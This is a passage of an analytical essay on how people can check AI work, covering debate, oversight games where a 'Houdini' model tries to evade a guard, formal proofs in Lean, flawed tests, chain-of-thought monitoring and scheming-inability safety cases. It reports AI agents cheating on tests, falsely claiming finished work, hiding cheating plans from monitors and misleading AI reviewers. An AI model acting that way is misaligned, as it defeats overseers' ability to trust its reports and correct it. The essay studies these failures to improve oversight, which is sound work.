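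Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. This doesn't prove that telling judges to focus on physical evidence would make them more accurate, but that would be easy to test.

If people are slow and easily misled, a company might prefer a cheap AI judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns against assuming that human and AI judges are interchangeable. Its human experiment compared debate with consultancy and with group discussion, including groups of one person and two AI models.

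### Oversight as a game between unequal players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how oversight changes as AI improves by having AI models play four games against each other. In each game, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. The researchers rated the players with Elo, the rating system used in chess. On a single Elo scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. But a generally weaker model may still be good at guarding, so they gave each model separate scores for general ability and for each role.

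Engels and colleagues then used these scores to estimate how often a chain of guards would succeed. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the guard for the next, until the chain reaches the system that people want to use. The chain succeeds only if every check in it succeeds. The table gives the estimated success rates when the final system is 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

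| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading two AIs' arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among the players and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the final system gets stronger. Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed between the two sides would be right half the time. More encouragingly, on three of the four sets of questions, better judges assessed debates more accurately, while better debaters were not noticeably better at fooling them.

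These games are weak evidence about real oversight. In the wargame, another AI narrated the story and decided whether the escape had succeeded, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The code contained simple backdoors that people would often have found obvious, but a real attacker could spread a backdoor across many files. The debates assumed that the two AIs would oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

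No person played as a Guard either, so the percentages don't measure human checking. In a chain like this, people would at most check the first and weakest model themselves and would have to trust the rest. That makes the method more a way to justify handing the checking to AIs than a way to avoid doing so.

### AI reviewers that share a blind spot

Companies already use AI critics to review code. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site. That estimate isn't independent, and it covers only bugs that caused a known incident. It also doesn't include how many false alarms an engineer would have to investigate to find each real bug.

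Anthropic attributes those bugs to its engineers, but the reviewer now mostly reads code written by a model much like itself, and it may be worse at finding that model's bugs than a person's. The model that wrote the code has presumably fixed the mistakes it could recognise, and a similar model is most likely to miss the ones that remain. A fresh reading can still help, since an AI asked to look for bugs may notice a slip it made while working on something else, just as people find typos when they reread their own writing.

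Adding more copies of the reviewer does little about a shared blind spot. If each copy misses 5% of flaws, and no copy can see 4% of all flaws, two copies together will miss slightly more than 4%, and a hundred will still miss about 4%.

A reviewer from another company may have different blind spots, though developers train their models on much of the same text. One way to check is to run both reviewers on the same set of past bugs. If each missed two thirds of the bugs and their mistakes were independent, about 44% of the bugs would get past both. If 60% got past both, the second reviewer would be adding much less than an independent one would. Some of that overlap would come from bugs that are hard for any reviewer to catch, but those bugs would still get through.

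Debate rewards AIs for revealing what they know, so it might stop one from hiding a flaw. But when both debaters are copies of one model, debate can't reveal a flaw that neither copy has noticed. Barnes and Christiano accept this limit because they are trying to prevent harm from AI systems that know their plans are bad, rather than from incompetent ones, but a person who has to approve the work needs protection from both.

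### When the critic has nothing to say

The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the goal of debate as grounding every answer that people rely on in something a human has fully understood. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of how this could work for code. An AI critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI that wrote the code traces the calculation and gets a different value. The critic disputes one step, which depends on a software library, and the AI that wrote the code cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. An engineer can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

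If the judge gets the version number wrong and approves bad code, she has made a mistake on a question she was competent to answer. She is the final check on that objection, and the critic's honesty doesn't matter because she hasn't taken its word for anything.

But if the critic has no objections, the engineer has no specific claim to check. She can only reason that the critic would have earned a reward for finding a fault. That gives her a reason to trust the critic, but she still doesn't know whether it was able to find the fault or was secretly cooperating with the code's author. She is therefore relying on the critic to judge whether the code has other faults.

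The same problem affects answers from an AI that has finished training. Irving and colleagues intend debate mainly for training, and suggest saving human time by having a model predict the judge's verdict in most of the training debates. They note that the finished system can answer without a debate, so a person using it may see no objections to its answer and have to trust that training made it honest. She could ask for a new debate on an important answer, but if the critic found nothing wrong, she would still be relying on the critic.

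A human judge can reduce her reliance on an AI critic by checking some undisputed claims at random and by planting faults to see whether the critic finds them. But if a fault is rare and neither she nor the critic would recognise it, the critic's failure to object protects her little more than the first AI's own assurance.

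## Can AI work be required in a form that is easy to check?

When an AI critic finds no faults, it gives a reviewer nothing to check. She could refuse any work that doesn't come with evidence that it is correct, so that the AI does the extra work of making its output checkable. The best evidence is a formal proof, because a computer can check every step. Tests are weaker because they cover only some cases. An explanation written for a human reader is weaker still, since it can be clear and convincing but wrong. A record of the AI's reasoning can also be wrong, and it may be harder to follow.

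### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one against fixed rules. In Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write such proofs, a small program called the kernel does this checking.

Lean can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. If one number is k + k and the other is m + m, the proof has to supply a number that gives their sum when added to itself. That number is k + m, and the proof must then show, one rule of arithmetic at a time, that (k + k) + (m + m) equals (k + m) + (k + m). If any step breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof.

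Lean's kernel checks every proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it, so even a scheming AI can't get a false theorem past it unless Lean itself has a fault. People still have to check that the theorem matches what they meant, that its definitions are right, and that the proof adds no assumptions. If someone defined "even" so that every number counted, Lean would accept a proof that any given number is even, but the result would be worthless.

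Computer checking saves the most work when a proof is too long for people to referee. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales submitted a proof about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of text and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

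Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude translated a proof of that theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, the only Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. That line says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and a schoolchild could compare it with a textbook. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that by November Anthropic could formalise the theorem in 30 hours.

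The same article covers the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem whose proof about 100 mathematicians had divided among themselves. A start-up called Axiom Math has now formalised the proof and says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Mathematicians' trust in each other's work had been largely justified, but they no longer have to rely on it for this proof. They still have to check the theorem's statement, which lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and that takes far more expertise than checking the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

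Lean can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that appeared as checked because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, but training that rewards an AI for whatever Lean accepts would also reward it for finding another one. Checking important proofs with a second, independently written program would make such a trick much less likely to work.

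### 722 manuscripts, some with proofs and some without

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), Lean proofs cover 300 of the main results, or about 42% by OpenAI's count. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third.

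OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Mowshowitz points out in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three had a Lean proof. If someone had tried to formalise the faulty argument, Lean would have rejected it.

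The company also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with statements, hypotheses and citations, as well as proofs, among the reasons. Lean offers less protection against a wrong statement, because it will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

Nobody can infer from the seventeen corrections in the first few days how many errors remain, because hardly anyone can read the papers. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted have not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes' *OpenAI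 Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI accepts that the proofs without Lean versions may contain errors.

Even for the results with Lean proofs, Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. But specialists could divide up and finish the work of comparing 300 statements with 300 known problems, while nobody can say the same of reading 722 papers.

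### A true theorem and an unchecked paper

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI said its model had proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The company released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the result but could learn little from the paper, which Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said "is not written for humans."

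The Lean proof and the paper then turned out not to match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this happens with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which gives −1 at x = 0 when the right answer is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone told only that Lean had accepted "the proof" might have thought the faulty argument was sound.

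In the Navier–Stokes case, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

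The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a good deal to a mathematician who uses the four-derivative estimate in her own work, because the Lean proof gives her no reason to trust that estimate.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will stop. This result concerns the worst case, and mathematicians usually understand each other's papers well enough. But it gives a reason to doubt that anyone will automate the last human job of reading the theorem and deciding whether it is the right statement.

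### Proving the wrong thing

Checking AI work can be difficult even for the best-qualified people. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It gave the material to five eminent physicists, including Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the problem.

The committee concentrated on whether the definitions and the theorem in the Lean code matched the standard ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied, but told reporters that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page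 written proof (Mint, *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

People can remain the final check on work they can't follow. In one case, five experts judged roughly a million lines of code in about two weeks, because they could concentrate on the theorem the code was meant to prove. If they misjudged the theorem, they erred on a question they were competent to answer.

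Some people think they did misjudge it. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description explicitly excludes this kind of result. Under that description, a proof that some limiting theory exists doesn't count unless it also establishes the theory's important properties, and he says OpenAI's proof does not. The dispute is about what the problem was, not about any error in the Lean proof.

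Less careful specifications can fail more simply, by misstating the problem. In January, a participant in a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) looked up the formal statement behind someone else's claimed solution to Navier–Stokes. He remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated and full of problems. He thought the statement was wrong, in which case even a valid proof of it would not have solved Navier–Stokes.

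### Software and its tests

Engineers can also prove a program correct if they can write down what it should do. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, so the company must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. Sorting needs only those two conditions, but nobody could write down every condition for an office assistant or a web browser, so companies mostly rely on tests.

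In July 2026, Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, produced 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, one person would have needed about eight months of full-time work to read them.

A port of a program is unusually easy to test, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run both on the same input and compare the results. But developers tend to add tests after they find bugs, so an old test suite mostly covers the ways the old code failed. The new code can fail in other ways, such as slowly using up memory over a week, which tests that finish in seconds would miss. Passing the tests is strong evidence about the behaviour they cover, but someone still has to work out which behaviour they don't cover.

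Tests can be wrong even after people have checked them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding problems that human developers had already screened. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about one in six of the whole set, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The remaining problems are probably better, because the auditors picked ones that were likely to be faulty.

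A test that accepts bad work is harder to notice than one that rejects good work, and an AI under pressure to pass may find the flaw. For example, it might write code that recognises the test's input and prints the expected answer. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

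These figures are weak evidence about ordinary tasks, which have honest solutions, and both companies have since released newer models. But an engineer often doesn't know in advance whether a task is possible. She can keep some tests hidden and stop the AI from editing the others. If she sends the work back every time it fails a hidden test, though, she gradually reveals what those tests require, and she may end up with code that passes them and does little else.

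### Explanations written for a reader

Much work has no useful test, so a company might ask for an explanation that a person can follow. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models to give such explanations. A large model wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judged whether each solution was correct. In some rounds the large model was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In others it had to produce wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, which then learned from them.

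As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the honest solutions. However, a model trained only to get the right answer solved more of the problems, a difference the paper calls a "legibility tax". People also got worse at judging the solutions designed to fool them. Training for a checker's approval can therefore produce clear explanations or convincing deceptions, depending on what is rewarded, and on harder work nobody would have an answer key to tell the two apart.

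A company could avoid some of the drawbacks of requiring checkable work by having one model solve the problem in any form and another explain the solution. Something similar happened after the Yang–Mills release. Woit reports that within hours of the Lean code appearing, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone then has to check that such an explanation is faithful to the code. In mathematics this problem is tolerable, because a bad explanation doesn't make the theorem false. But if an AI has recommended a change to a model's training, there may be no proof behind the explanation. An accurate account of the AI's reasoning, even if that reasoning was bad, would then be more useful than a clear account of reasoning it didn't use.

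### Reading the reasoning itself

The AI's chain of thought might supply that faithful account. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) found that a second model caught a coding agent's cheating far more often when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The agent sometimes wrote that it would bypass the tests. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to cheat without writing down its plans.

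Anthropic's reward-code error shows how easily a company can train on a model's reasoning by accident. Reasoning can also become less readable from one model to the next. OpenAI reports reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning its reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour. A customer could not restore readable reasoning by asking Astra to explain itself, because Astra would produce the explanation, like its other writing, for her approval.

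### Proofs about the real world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components for extending formal proof to AI systems that act in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, and people can audit that proof.

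Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The world model contains equations for rainfall, water level and flow. Under the specification, the water must never come within three metres of the top of the dam, and releases must never flood the town below. The verifier proves that the AI will keep to both limits for every pattern of rain the model allows.

A proof cannot establish that the model of the dam is accurate. A model that treated Oroville's spillway as solid could have led to a valid proof that the dam was safe. A proof also cannot establish that the specification covers everything people care about, such as the fish downstream.

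Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds only relative to the model, but they reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can include its own uncertainty and err on the side of caution, for example by allowing for worse storms than anyone has recorded. Engineers can also watch for signs that the world no longer matches the model and switch to a simpler, safer controller if they see any. Every safety argument depends on assumptions about the world, so it is better to write them down where people can dispute them.

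That reply is persuasive for a dam, where engineers know the physics and can measure the water, but much less so for an AI that talks to millions of people or does its own research. Nobody has equations for how people respond to advice, and a model that allowed for every possible response would rule out nearly everything the AI might do.

### What the requirement costs

In mathematics, producing a formal proof now takes only modest extra time. According to Mint, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve Navier–Stokes and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, which increased the total time by about a fifth. The bigger drawback of strictly requiring formal proofs is the work that the rule would exclude. If OpenAI had published only results with Lean proofs, it would have held back more than half of its October release, including the three faulty papers and probably a good deal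 of correct work. A company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to make exceptions.

A certificate from Lean shows that a proof is correct, but it doesn't give people an understanding of the ideas in the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find new uses for OpenAI's results once they understand the ideas in them. If nobody comes to understand those ideas, people will have to leave the applications to AI as well.

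Requiring AI work in a form that is easy to check does not remove the need for human time either. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which the cost of automating work keeps falling, while human time and experience limit how cheaply people can verify it. They warn of "counterfeit utility", output that scores well on whatever people measure but doesn't give them what they wanted. The model is theoretical and isn't evidence that this has happened, but the coding agents that cheat on tests are a small example.

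For some critical work, nobody can write the specification. An engineer can specify that the reward code must not receive a model's reasoning, but she can't specify what makes an experiment on one model good evidence about the next model, or what makes a research direction worth several years of work. If her company still insists on a checkable answer, she may end up testing whether a model answers 500 questions truthfully when she wanted to know whether it is honest.

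## Can people check the argument that the next AI system is safe?

Truthful answers to 500 questions are only part of the evidence a company needs before it deploys a new model. It also needs a safety assessment, which is an overall judgment of how likely the model is to be dangerous, based on many pieces of evidence. A mistake in that judgment can affect later models because, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), frontier models already help develop their successors.

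Bowkis and colleagues describe a leading plan for making very capable AI safe. People first establish that one AI agent is not scheming. That agent then helps them study a slightly more capable one, which, if it passes, helps them study the next. Each assessment must establish both that the new agent is not scheming and that people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the agent after it.

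If each step had a 2% chance of passing a dangerous agent, the chance of passing at least one over ten steps would be about 18%. Later checks would then be weaker, because a dangerous agent would be helping with them.

### Research that experiments can settle

Carlsmith divides safety research by how people can evaluate it. In the easiest case, they only have to see whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. Most science takes more judgment, but people can check that judgment with experiments and mathematics. He calls research "conceptual" when people can't use either to show whether it is right before they have to rely on it, and can only think and argue about it. Philosophy is his main example. Relativity doesn't count as conceptual in this sense, even though it took a conceptual leap, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

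Much safety research is empirical. For example, researchers have given models hidden objectives to test which auditing techniques find them. Carlsmith expects people to judge such work about as well as they judge biology or physics. But somebody also has to combine the results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and he considers this task at least partly conceptual. People have a much weaker record on conceptual questions, which experts often dispute indefinitely.

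He hopes that AI can first do a huge amount of empirical research, some of which will make the conceptual work easier to check. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether a method such as debate helps people find the mistakes they had missed. A method that did well in these trials would deserve more trust on questions whose answers nobody knows.

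Some readers of the essay objected that experiments depend on conceptual work. One had found two measurements of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only have produced the same two numbers. The reader thought one experiment rested on a false assumption and measured something else, probably how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between cells. Carlsmith replied that further experiments can test this explanation once somebody suggests it. That is true, but it doesn't help a reviewer when nobody has thought of the explanation.

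Another reader worried that an AI might learn to produce research that looks good to people instead of research that is good. The two would be hard to tell apart on problems people can judge. The string theory trial partly addresses this worry, because specialists would know the right answer even though the participants didn't. But the trial could not expose a mistake that the specialists shared.

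### Automated researchers and ten measurable faults

Some evidence now supports the empirical half of this plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and inventing claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, with about 30 minutes of training per method. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

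A separate program tested each trained model on three to five public benchmarks and measured how much the method had closed the gap between the original score and a perfect one. It combined these results as a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 63% and the geometric mean about 43%. With no improvement on the third, the geometric mean would be zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

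According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains carried over to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods tuned on only one benchmark, rather than several, did not generalise.

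Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for these faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which participants proposed one. The comparison favoured the agents, because participants could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

People could choose the benchmarks and read the scores without understanding all 1,601 methods the agents proposed. But they relied on AI monitors to look for cheating, which the monitors found in 39 attempts (2.4%). None of those became a reported result. In most of them, agents reran an unchanged method hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight, agents tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve their plans. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cheating cases, and because it also powered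 the agents, it may have shared their blind spots.

In a further test, which resembled a link in the chain, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 examples. After 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had used Petri, the automated audit tool that produced the final scores, to improve its methods, so the two versions of Opus may be further apart on other measures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

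*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* claimed that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The later version of the paper is more cautious. It refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" and limits its title to well-characterised failures. That is a fairer description, because fallible people still decide what to measure, and some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

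### How a careful assessment can be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues worry about a failure that such scores don't rule out, in which developers have not made the next system safe but good-looking evidence convinces them that they have. They set aside scheming, as well as the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the system and everyone knows it.

This can happen because they have to infer alignment from proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and signals from inside the network. A developer who wants a better coding model, by contrast, can test it directly by giving it code to write.

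Even routine-looking work on proxies involves judgment. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenarios and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. If it searches mainly for crude lies, it may truthfully report finding no deception, and whoever writes the safety assessment may wrongly assume that this rules out subtler deception too.

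People still make most of the important judgments, such as whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of this work, designing the measurements and eventually drafting the assessments, while people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants. If an agent designed a flawed measure of honesty, every study that used the measure to improve a model would inherit the flaw.

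Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers miss, and some of those will be less obvious than naming a test file "scheming_test.py". Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the wording of a test might reveal its purpose in a way no reviewer would think to check. Agents produce so much research that it is harder to see how the studies depend on one another. Copies of one model are likely to make related mistakes because they share their training. Finally, research on very advanced systems may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

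Some of these reasons have more evidence than others. Agents already produce huge amounts of work and cheat on some tests, but arguments beyond human understanding are still a prediction. Related mistakes are a different kind of problem because they can spoil an assessment even if every study in it is sound when judged alone.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Ten reassuring papers might all assume, for example, the same theory of how AI models acquire their character. Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers for this case, but some invented ones can illustrate it.

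Suppose a reviewer thinks the agent is as likely to be scheming as not before reading the papers. Each paper reports a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time, so each pass favours safety by 2 to 1. The agent passes all ten tests.

If 2,000 reviewers were in this position, 1,000 with safe agents and 1,000 with scheming ones, all the safe agents would pass every test. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent would pass all ten with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so about one of the 1,000 would pass. About 1,001 agents would pass in total, and about one of them, or 0.1%, would be scheming.

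But suppose all ten tests rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, every agent passes, scheming or not. Then about 100 of the 1,000 scheming agents pass for that reason, and roughly one more passes by luck. About 101 of the 1,101 agents that pass, or 9%, are scheming. A reviewer who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk about ninetyfold, even if she made no mistakes in reading them.

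| Evidence, all of it reassuring | Chance that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | about 0.1% |
| Ten papers resting on one assumption, 10% likely to be false | about 9% |
| A thousand papers resting on that same assumption | about 9% |
| Two sets of five papers, each resting on its own unrelated assumption, 10% likely to be false | about 1.6% |
| Ten papers resting on one assumption, 1% likely to be false | about 1.1% |

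A company can strengthen its safety argument a great deal by testing an assumption that its agents' papers share, or by finding evidence that doesn't depend on it. Having the agents write another 990 papers that rest on the same assumption would barely help.

A person can easily check the arithmetic, but she also has to know that the assumption exists and how likely it is to be false. Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal how they are connected. If two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the coins match, knowing one of the three results doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that relied on the assumption that it couldn't would fail at the same time.

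One response is to reduce the evidence to an amount that people can examine closely. An agent could select the few most important papers, but people would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would indicate how well those studies captured the research. But if the original research rested on a false assumption, new studies that made the same assumption might still allow very accurate predictions.

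### What reviewers found in a real safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, which lets outsiders see how well people can check such an argument. The company argues that the model is too limited to cause severe harm by scheming, without addressing whether it is aligned. To cause such harm, the model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at hiding its actions as the most skilled humans. Tests suggested that it could do neither well enough.

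The argument depends on human oversight. In the diagram of its case, DeepMind claims that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and infers that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for the "threat modelling and examples" that DeepMind lists as support for this claim. They found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees, with no evidence of how well reviewers and monitors perform in practice. The case also did not specify what the oversight would consist of.

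Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight's losses fall short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but losses from the CrowdStrike update were well above it. Both were accidents that nobody tried to hide, so they show that a harmful change can get past ordinary controls without stealth.

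An AI may also be harder to oversee than an employee. It can produce work faster than people can review it, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. DeepMind had acknowledged several of these problems, including the risk that large volumes of AI-written code would weaken review, but had not resolved them. A safety case that relies on people to catch a model's harmful actions needs evidence that they can do so.

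The reviewers also found a real example of overlapping evidence. DeepMind used eleven tasks to measure whether the model understood its situation, but nine of them required it to realise that it could finish only by changing a configuration file. A model that was bad at realising this would fail all nine, even if it understood its situation in other ways. Barrett and colleagues therefore refused to count the tasks as eleven separate pieces of evidence. They considered estimating the strength of the evidence numerically, as in the ten-paper example, but reported no numbers because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

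This result is fairly encouraging for human checking. Six people working about a day a week for three months found serious gaps in DeepMind's argument, with little help from the company. They could do this because DeepMind had set out its reasoning unusually clearly, which the reviewers praised. But finding that a premise lacks evidence is easier than establishing whether it is true. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

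The argument that a model is too limited to do serious harm will not last, because companies are deliberately building models with more of the abilities that such harm would require. Once a model could do serious harm if it tried, reviewers would have to judge either other safeguards or whether the model would try. Judging whether it would try depends much more on proxies.

### Whether later work would correct the mistake

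Carlsmith argues that a developer can start again if a flawed idea ruins an attempt to make a model more capable, but may get no second attempt if a flawed safety case lets a catastrophically dangerous system into use. Safety researchers therefore may not be able to rely on correcting a bad assessment by watching what the system does and revising their theories, the way later work corrects many errors in other sciences. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that people can't count on iteration for the hardest judgments, so AI agents would have to be reliable the first time. They say it is still an unsolved problem how to train agents to do this, for example by training them on easier tasks.

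This argument is strongest for systems powerful enough to do irreversible damage. If developers wrongly judge a weaker system to be safe, the result may be an embarrassing incident that exposes their false assumption. They can learn a lot from such incidents as long as they are survivable. But those lessons may not apply to a more capable system, especially one that is scheming and has reason to behave well until misbehaving would succeed.

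Researchers can also get some feedback without releasing anything. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Because the first team knows what it hid, it can measure how many errors the second team misses and which kinds. That would give a company a much better idea of how far to trust its reviewers, although the exercise can't count false claims that both teams believe.

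## Can people check AI advice on strategy, policy and research direction?

Advice about what to do is harder to check than a safety assessment. A safety assessment makes a claim that is true or false, even if nobody can safely find out which, but the quality of advice also depends on what would happen under some other choice and on how much people care about each outcome. Companies already sell AI advice of this kind. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British start-up that builds AI forecasters, gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation of its industry and has worked for the British government.

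### Advice to license AI models

Suppose a minister asks an AI system whether her government should require a licence to train frontier models (the most capable ones). In its memo, the AI recommends licensing and states that the scheme would cover twelve companies, cost $40 million a year, and cut the chance of a serious accident over the next ten years from 10% to 6%.

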